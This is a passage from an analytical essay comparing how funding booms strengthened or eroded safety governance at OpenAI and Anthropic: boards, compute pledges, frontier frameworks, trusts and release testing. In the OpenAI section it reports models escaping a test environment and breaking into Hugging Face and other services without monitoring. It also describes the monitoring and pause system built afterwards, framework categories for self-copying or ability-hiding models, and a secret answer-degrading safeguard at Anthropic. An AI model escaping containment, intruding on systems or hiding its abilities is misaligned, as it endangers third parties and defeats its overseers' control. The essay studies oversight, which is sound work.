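| November 2023 | Nonprofit board | Directors dismiss Altman, who returns within five days | Pending sale of employees' shares | Weakened |
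| May 2024 | Safety team and compute earmark | OpenAI closes the team behind the pledge | Employees' share sale, completed in February 2024 | Team partly replaced, earmark weakened |
| May 2024 | Right to speak out | OpenAI gives up its threat to take shares from critics | The same share sale | Strengthened |
| September 2024 | Board committee | Altman leaves the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay releases | $6.6 billion raised in October 2024 | Strengthened |
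| April 2025 | Frontier safety framework | New version, with a clause on rivals' releases | Funding round of up to $40 billion, announced two weeks earlier | Mixed |
| April 2025 | Release testing | The Financial Times reports much shorter tests | The same round | Weakened, if the report is right |
| October 2025 | Nonprofit control | Restructuring ends the cap and the nonprofit's direct management | Part of the same round depends on it | Mixed |
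| July 2026 | Safety team | Reported closure of the preparedness team; safety merges with research | Fast revenue growth | Disputed |
| August 2026 | Framework and release testing | OpenAI pauses some training and slows a model | Fast revenue growth | Strengthened |
| October 2026 | Right to speak out | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Revenue stops growing | Disputed |
| November 2026 | Release testing | Outside assessors start work inside OpenAI | A $20 billion funding round runs into difficulty | Strengthened |

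### The Charter, the profit cap and ChatGPT

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In its 2018 Charter, it said its primary duty was to humanity and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise could greatly delay OpenAI's own work, but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

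The promise formally survived the 2025 restructuring. According to a comparison on index.vn, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out. If those principles replace the Charter, omitting the promise is erosion, because they contain nothing equivalent.

In 2019, OpenAI concluded that donations couldn't pay for the compute it needed, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control to take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap limited what investors could gain from haste, but it wasn't a safety institution in its own right because it couldn't stop a release. In 2023, The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rule so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would become about 250 times after five years and about 620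 times after ten.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that began its boom, on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied that the underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. The launch may therefore have added little danger. But directors who learn about launches from social media can't stop them, and new money can't explain the board's weak position, since most of it came afterwards. The evidence from Brazilian towns suggests that a windfall does the most damage where checks are already weak.

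### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The nonprofit board's power to remove the chief executive was OpenAI's strongest formal check. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors used it to dismiss Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

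Many of the people who signed were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Employees had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman, the board's poor explanation and pressure from colleagues. It is hard to separate these motives by comparing employees who held a lot of stock with those who held little, because more than 90% of the staff signed, leaving few non-signers to compare.

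The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The reversal was therefore not a case of money overruling a safety decision. But a board would need the same power of dismissal to enforce a safety decision against a chief executive, and OpenAI's directors now know that employees, who may have a lot of money at stake, can reverse a dismissal by threatening to leave. The board has therefore lost much of its practical authority, although it kept its legal authority.

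### The pledge of 20% of compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem. It called the team its main bet on basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so the wording did not reserve all of that compute for Superalignment.

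The pledge was for a fixed amount of compute, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and therefore pledged 20. If its total later grew to 400 units, those 20 would be only 5% of it. The pledge also had no timetable. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have provided almost nothing until the summer of 2026 and still been on time.

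Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for more between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

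Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and set out an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of models under development and less on theories about future ones.

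In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in moving the researchers into the wider research division, where they would no longer be isolated, but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. The move can count as a partial replacement for the team, but OpenAI made no comparable public commitment to replace the reserved compute.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five said access to compute got worse after Sutskever took part in the failed dismissal of Altman, while one said the problem had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team suffered mainly because it lost Sutskever, its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. That resembles the conglomerate that Glaser and colleagues studied, where well-connected managers got more of any unexpected cash. It doesn't fit voracity well, because senior managers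 firmly controlled who got what.

Superalignment is also an exception to the prediction that a boom increases the kinds of safety work money can buy, because chips were scarce in 2023. A large budget would not have gotten the team enough chips without a rule that protected its share.

### What departing employees could say

Kahn also described the agreements that OpenAI made departing employees sign. Anyone who refused to sign, criticized the company, or even acknowledged the clause that forbade criticism could lose shares they had already earned. When OpenAI's valuation tripled in 2023, the amount of money employees could lose by speaking out roughly tripled too.

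After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that the company would change its paperwork. The change strengthened the right to speak out, but only after a reporter had made the restriction public.

### A stronger committee, a new framework and shorter tests

In late May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. That September, Altman left it, and it became an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority to delay a release. About two weeks later, the company raised $6.6 billion. Safety oversight can therefore become stronger just as money arrives. An observer who expected erosion might easily have left this episode out of the record.

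Most of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, dates from December 2023, and the company replaced it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them, and clearer instructions for staff. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported new categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category. It planned to handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used the models.

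Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A more significant clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. The company must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

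OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions. The clause therefore weakens the framework even if the company never uses it, because managers who want to launch can now argue that a competitor has already changed the situation. The new version is stronger elsewhere. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but found that it committed OpenAI to little because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

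That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given employees and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

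In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also reports working with a growing range of outside testers since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these testers looked at cyberattacks, laboratory planning, deception and several other risks.

The accident model from the metal mines would predict more testers with less time each during a boom. OpenAI's record matches the model most closely here, but the evidence depends on anonymous accounts and compares only a few launches. Automation may also have reduced the time testing needed. But an automated test may not find a danger that nobody has thought to look for, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests such dangers can take months to find.

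### The October 2025 restructuring

The restructuring is the clearest link between money and a change in OpenAI's institutions. OpenAI wanted to replace capped returns with ordinary shares, which it said would help it raise the enormous sums it needed for computing. SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, disclosed that the round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

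Investors got only part of what OpenAI had first proposed. In December 2024, the company planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and pressure from critics. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* had argued that giving up control would violate the nonprofit's duty to the people it exists to benefit.

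In the final arrangement, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the valuation rises tenfold within 15 years. The Fletcher School put the stake at about $130 billion, based on a company valuation of just over $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March.

By exchanging the cap for a 26% stake, the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on an enormous success, which was the outcome the cap existed for. In return, it gained a larger claim on a smaller success. Suppose investors' and employees' capped claims totaled $300 billion. If OpenAI produced $350 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the old rule, compared with $91 billion now. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9.7 trillion under the old rule, compared with $2.6 trillion now, before counting the warrant.

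The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to care about the share price now. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $13 billion, and its Safety and Security Committee can cause such a fall by halting a launch. The attorneys general partly addressed this conflict. They kept the committee's power to halt a model, required the company's board to consider only the mission when deciding safety matters, and required the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. OpenAI must also notify them of important changes to its governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, predicted that "safety will be prioritized".

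OpenAI had until October 2026 to put two directors on the nonprofit's board who don't also sit on the company's board, and outsiders can now check whether it did. It is harder to find out whether the safety committee would use its powers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the committee's right to stop a release, but its members must decide whether to use it.

Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The wording could matter because the company's board may consider only the mission on safety questions. But the critics' letter quotes a purpose from OpenAI's articles of incorporation that already lacked the word, so the change probably had little legal effect.

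### New teams, then a pause

OpenAI's safety teams changed again in July 2026, when the company merged safety with research and reportedly closed its preparedness team, though it disputes the closure. The merger resembles the one that followed Superalignment's closure in 2024. It could let safety staff learn about new models earlier, but it could also make them answer to a manager whose main job is to finish those models.

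The same month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, so the lack of monitoring here looks more like a gap that had always existed than a check that success had weakened.

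On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. After more than three weeks of further evaluation, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had rated a model "critical".

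OpenAI also accepted delays in training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models it was about to deploy. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold and left many other tasks waiting until they could meet stricter security rules. By October 23, it was resuming frontier training, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

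The new safeguards also use compute. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If an investigator reports a likely breach of a critical security limit, and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Constantin described the monitoring as taking a fifth of the machine, but OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If the company used 30 of every 100 units of compute for monitored work, the detectors would need about six more.

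These delays came while OpenAI's revenue was growing by 50% a quarter, so they are evidence against the idea that a boom always shortens tests. They fit the accident model if the break-in led OpenAI to expect more harm from another accident, as a nearby disaster led coal mines to slow down. The Astra case also shows that OpenAI could still hold back a valuable model under its April 2025 framework without outside help.

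OpenAI is now rewriting that framework because, the company says, it no longer suits the models it is building. In May 2026, it had already published a second document that applies parts of the framework to meet new state and European laws, which makes those parts harder to abandon (OpenAI, 2026). For the rest, a director could check whether a "critical" rating in the new text still obliges the company to slow development.

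### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. It later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was. On October 9, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

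The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI and, according to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

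Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have permission to talk to METR and still send it something the rules forbid. A member of the Safety and Security Committee could test the accounts by reading the rule and the messages, and by finding out how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who had raised no safety concerns. The dismissals came around the time revenue stopped growing and while OpenAI was preparing to go public. A company in that position has reasons to control information more tightly, but no public evidence connects the dismissals to money.

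Even a justified dismissal can weaken a check if it makes other employees afraid to report problems. The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and it did so within weeks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The rules cover a secure place on site, discussions with employees, how to settle disputes and how to publish results. The assessors could replace some of the information that the three researchers used to provide, but only if the remaining employees are willing to talk to them.

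## Reading the record at Anthropic

Anthropic's record is as mixed as OpenAI's. As the company grew rich, it dropped its promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind. But its Long-Term Benefit Trust gained a majority on the board, and the company lost a military contract rather than lift its limits on the use of Claude.

The table below uses the same method as for OpenAI. The timing of a change is again weak evidence of its cause, because Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in September 2023 to $1.5 trillion in November 2026.

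| Date | Safety institution | What changed | Nearest financial event | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Frontier safety framework | The first Responsible Scaling Policy implies a pause in training if safeguards fall behind | Valuation of about $4 billion | Strengthened |
| October 2023 | Trust | Lawyers for Anthropic describe a trust that will gain the power to elect most directors | The same valuation | Strengthened on paper |
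| October 2024 | Frontier safety framework | Version 2 replaces numerical limits with looser descriptions | A higher valuation than in 2023 | Weakened |
| February 2026 | Frontier safety framework | Version 3 drops the pause and adds a roadmap, risk reports and some outside review | $30 billion raised at a valuation of $380 billion | Weakened, partly replaced |
| February 2026 | Limits on use | Anthropic refuses to give the military unrestricted access to Claude | The same round | Upheld |
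| April 2026 | Trust | Directors chosen by the trust become a majority | $65 billion raised in May at a valuation of $965 billion | Strengthened |
| By June 2026 | Framework and trust | Version 3.2 gives the trust powers over the review of risk reports | The same round | Strengthened |
| By October 2026 | Trust | One of the trust's four board seats is vacant | Preparation for the share sale | Weakened while the vacancy lasts |
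| November 2026 | Trust | The founders receive 50.1% of the general vote, and the trust keeps its four seats | Share sale at a valuation of $1.5 trillion | Mixed |

### The promise to pause training

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026, quotes a passage stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the models advance faster than the safeguards. The company would then have had to stop its most valuable work until the safeguards were ready.

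The promise to pause was weaker than many people remember. The policy only implied it, and from the start let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Employees still seem to have taken the policy seriously. One longtime critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said it "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the sirens.

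Version 2, in October 2024, relied less on numerical limits and more on qualitative descriptions of danger. An outsider can check whether a test score has passed a number, but has to trust the company's judgment on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to an attacker. For this reason, SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week, moving it from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI cut the score again in October 2025, to 1.7. Both cuts came before version 3 dropped the pause, so they reflect the loss of checkable limits.

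Anthropic published version 3 on February 24, 2026, and removed the pause commitment. The new version contains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also requires recurring risk reports and, in some cases, review by outside experts. Some safeguards became "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic thinks would keep risk low if every developer adopted them.

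### Erosion, replacement or correction

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy's fuller version of the argument, if one careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections take the lead, and the world may end up less safe.

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, largely agreed. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI accepted that no company can solve this problem alone, noted that version 3 did not lower any existing safeguard, and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. It also warned that many companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that they may drop their commitments too if Anthropic now considers its own unrealistic.

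Dropping the promise to pause made no difference if Anthropic would never have kept it, but there is little evidence on whether it would have. A prediction market's odds that Anthropic would ever pause fell from roughly a third when the policy was new to about 2% by June 2026, dropping at each revision. A one-in-three chance of a pause has some value. The odds also depend on whether a model ever becomes dangerous enough to require a pause, so they could have been low even for a company sure to keep its word.

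A promise to pause can also help even if it never leads to a pause. While the policy included that promise, managers who wanted to keep training had a reason to prepare safeguards early, and a safety researcher who asked for a delay could cite a written rule. Under version 3, the researcher has to persuade managers that a delay is wise.

Risk reports and outside review probably increased the information available about models that Anthropic has already built. But nothing in the new version requires the company to stop training the next model, as the old rule could. The change therefore eroded the check on training, though better reporting partly offset the loss. It may also have been an honest correction, but candor wouldn't restore the check.

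Kaplan's reason also looks weaker than it did in February. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals, so a leading company can pause alone, at least briefly and after a serious incident.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The law doesn't make a public benefit corporation's directors answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for creating a separate body to choose directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had all advised Anthropic on the design, described this body in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board.

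Critics doubted that the trust could do anything investors disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The trust was also slow to fill the board seats it was entitled to. The directors it appointed became a majority only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

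That majority did not last. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor loops, lists the directors as of October 7. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had voted to hold back a model and the other three had disagreed.

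The new charter also requires additional approval for one of the trust's four seats. If the trust and the approver can't agree on a candidate, the seat could stay empty, and the trust would again have only half of the sitting directors. A trustee who wants the majority to have practical effect should therefore fill vacancies quickly and find out whether the chief executive still has the deciding vote.

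The trust's character depends heavily on its members. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the five positions was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Appointees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* days before the public filing. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such trustees may be very good at noticing a conflict of interest but have to rely on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

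Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who said their involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### New powers over risk reports

Some oversight moved to the trust after Anthropic dropped the pause. By version 3.2, the trust could demand an outside review of a risk report and approve or reject the reviewers, and it was entitled to regular briefings. These powers address a weakness of many boards, which learn about risks only from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

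Management still makes most decisions. Under the policy's risk-report process, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate, as Sharma (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. But both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems already pose.

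The exception covers the argument a company under commercial pressure is most likely to use, since a rival will nearly always have a similar model. OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI decide for itself whether to relax its safeguards on related grounds. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, so their approval is a stronger check. The value of that check depends on who decides whether a case "relies heavily" on the argument. If managers decide, they could describe the same release as safe in its own right and avoid the vote.

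### The founders' votes and the trust's seats

Before the share sale, Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The co-founders' special share now carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits.

That vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the trust fills the other four. Investors had previously chosen one of the three, so the founders gained their seat from investors, not the trust. Zinner also reported that Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, hold shares with no general vote. The companies that gain most from Anthropic's spending on compute therefore can't use their shares to vote for faster growth.

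They have other ways to apply pressure. According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), some of Google's promised funding can depend on revenue targets, which are blacked out in the public version of the contract. A long delay could therefore cost Anthropic financing as well as sales. After the November share sale, $10 billion of that funding remained, a small amount compared with the company's cash.

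If a boom makes leaders spend more to stay in charge, a founder-controlled vote is one sign we would expect to see. But in the same year, the founders accepted a trust majority and new powers for the trustees, which counts against that explanation. Secure founders may also take more care to avoid a disaster years from now, as in the model of a politician who expects to keep office. The founders' 50.1% could protect a safety decision from impatient investors, but it could also shield the founders from people who think they have made a bad decision.

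### Changing the trust or suing to enforce it

The rules for overriding the trust have changed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* described a provision in Anthropic's charter under which holders of 75% of the voting stock, and later 85%, could change the trust's powers with the support of three quarters of the board. After a further amendment, loops found no override in the charter and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published the agreement with its share-sale filing on October 26.

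Mowshowitz reads that filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries a vote only on certain matters. Rijo reported that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses this stock, so a safety researcher who resigns in protest and joins a rival would have no further say.

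Requiring employees' support does restrain the founders, but many of those employees also own ordinary shares. If the trust's directors held back a valuable model, the people who could vote to overrule the trust would stand to gain from its launch. OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 just by threatening to resign, and Anthropic's employees have a formal vote.

The founders' control lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's powers don't expire, although an amendment could change them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

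Few parties can sue to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share can. Other shareholders can sue only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and they must stay at or above that level throughout the case.

Anthropic's size makes the threshold very high, at about $108 billion. Excluding Amazon's and Google's shares leaves 72% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, or about $1.08 trillion, and the threshold is a tenth of that. The true figure is somewhat lower because other partners also hold non-voting shares. Nobody who first bought shares in the offering can qualify before November 2027.

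In practice, enforcement falls mainly to the trustees, since the company and its founders are the ones the trustees may need to restrain. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect, because two attorneys general can enforce its safety committee's powers.

Anthropic amended its filing several times before the sale. Rijo found that the first amendment, dated November 2, left the governance terms unchanged. The cover of the third amendment, dated November 17, describes the same division of votes as the original October filing. The registration took effect the next day, according to Anthropic (2026).

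The trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy both date from 2023 and went through the same windfall. The trust kept its power to choose most directors, but the policy lost its main commitment. One likely reason is that management could rewrite the policy, whereas the trust rests on a charter and an agreement that can't be changed without the consent of several parties. This fits evidence from governments that a windfall does the most damage to checks that are easy to remove. The policy also faced a harder test, because a pause in training would have been very expensive, while the trust has not yet publicly blocked anything management wanted.

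### Delaying a release and pacing with rivals

Anthropic's filing allows the company to delay a model's release but does not require it to. The Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case, and Sharma reports that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that clearly gives the board the final say over a release.

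Anthropic has already used one of these options. In June 2026, it was offering Claude Mythos, one of its two most powerful models, only to about 200 vetted organizations in more than fifteen countries. Restricting access gives up sales, at least at first, but it may also make the model more desirable to the customers who get it. It is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than withholding a model from everyone.

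As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will take further steps to pace frontier AI only if the whole industry does the same. Anthropic's in-house institute took a similar position in a June 4 paper, three days after the company confidentially filed to go public. The institute argued that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and that a useful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop at once and verify that the others had stopped.

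An agreement of that kind would be better than a pause by one company, because no rival could take advantage of it. But no such agreement exists, and a company can keep training while it waits for one. The condition is therefore a weak check on Anthropic, even though it is reasonable as a global policy.

In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reported. Meeting that definition would bring extra safety rules into force. Mowshowitz describes using AI to build better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company believes it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. The progress the plan depends on would therefore also trigger the extra rules. A director could learn a lot by checking whether the definition stays the same once the company meets it, and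 whether the rules ever slow any work down.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is the strongest evidence against a simple decline in the company's commitment to safety. Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of Claude because it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, after talks collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government had never publicly applied to an American company. The same day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*.

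Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and sued. In late March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and both orders, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. A parallel designation survived an appeal and was still in force in June.

By then, Anthropic's growth appears to have made the contract alone easy to give up. Its 2024 revenue was about $380 million, judging by its twelvefold growth in 2025. If the contract had paid out within a single year, it would have been worth more than half of that, but only about 4% of 2025 revenue. Anthropic had also raised $30 billion in the month of the dispute.

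The risk to Anthropic's other business was larger. Anthropic told the court that the dispute endangered billions of dollars of 2026 revenue, when its revenue for all of 2025 had been less than $5 billion. Anthropic was suing over its losses and so had a reason to describe them as large, but other customers might well have avoided a supplier that the government had blacklisted. The new money let Anthropic afford to refuse, but it also meant the company had more to lose by refusing.

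The rentier effect seems to have helped safety here. Income from many other customers freed Anthropic from depending on a buyer that wanted fewer restrictions.

None of this proves that a poorer Anthropic would have given in. Its leaders may have held the same view when they had far less money, and a comparable refusal from before the boom would be better evidence about the effect of wealth.

The refusal may also have helped the business. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers reward visible restraint. Revenue growth alone could explain the rise. Still, a public refusal can improve a company's reputation, while few customers would notice if it trained its next model without pausing. SaferAI's low score was public during both funding rounds and didn't prevent either.

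A smaller episode in June supports the point about visibility. The documentation for Claude Fable 5, a new model, mentioned a safeguard that would secretly make the model's answers worse if someone appeared to be using it to build a rival's frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours and objected. About a day later, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible to users, but kept the restriction. The company corrected itself quickly because it had disclosed the practice, though obscurely.

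### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, the company's two best models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. They returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

The immediate cause of the halt was a report of a way around Fable's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive took to the White House. Amazon helped bring about the halt even though it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers and had a great deal to gain from Claude's sales. The government called the problem very serious but kept its evidence classified. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first program to reward people for finding security flaws, reviewed the public account and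 considered it "the model working as intended".

The withdrawal doesn't belong in the table because no safety institution inside Anthropic ordered it. It came after release and followed an official's reading of export law, not a limit the company had accepted in advance. A company can't prepare for such a withdrawal as it could for a published threshold, and the government could use the same power for reasons unrelated to safety.

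Anthropic's best models were unavailable for 19 days, nearly all in the second quarter, yet revenue more than doubled that quarter and kept growing in the next. This is a rough test of what losing those models costs the company, and the result is consistent with the earlier estimate that Anthropic could afford a delay of 90 days.

The test is weak because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Mythos was open to few customers, so the company had little established revenue from either to lose. Investors could also blame the government for the 19-day halt. If Anthropic's own board had ordered it, they might have worried that the board would order another.

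## Separating money from rivalry, rising risk and politics

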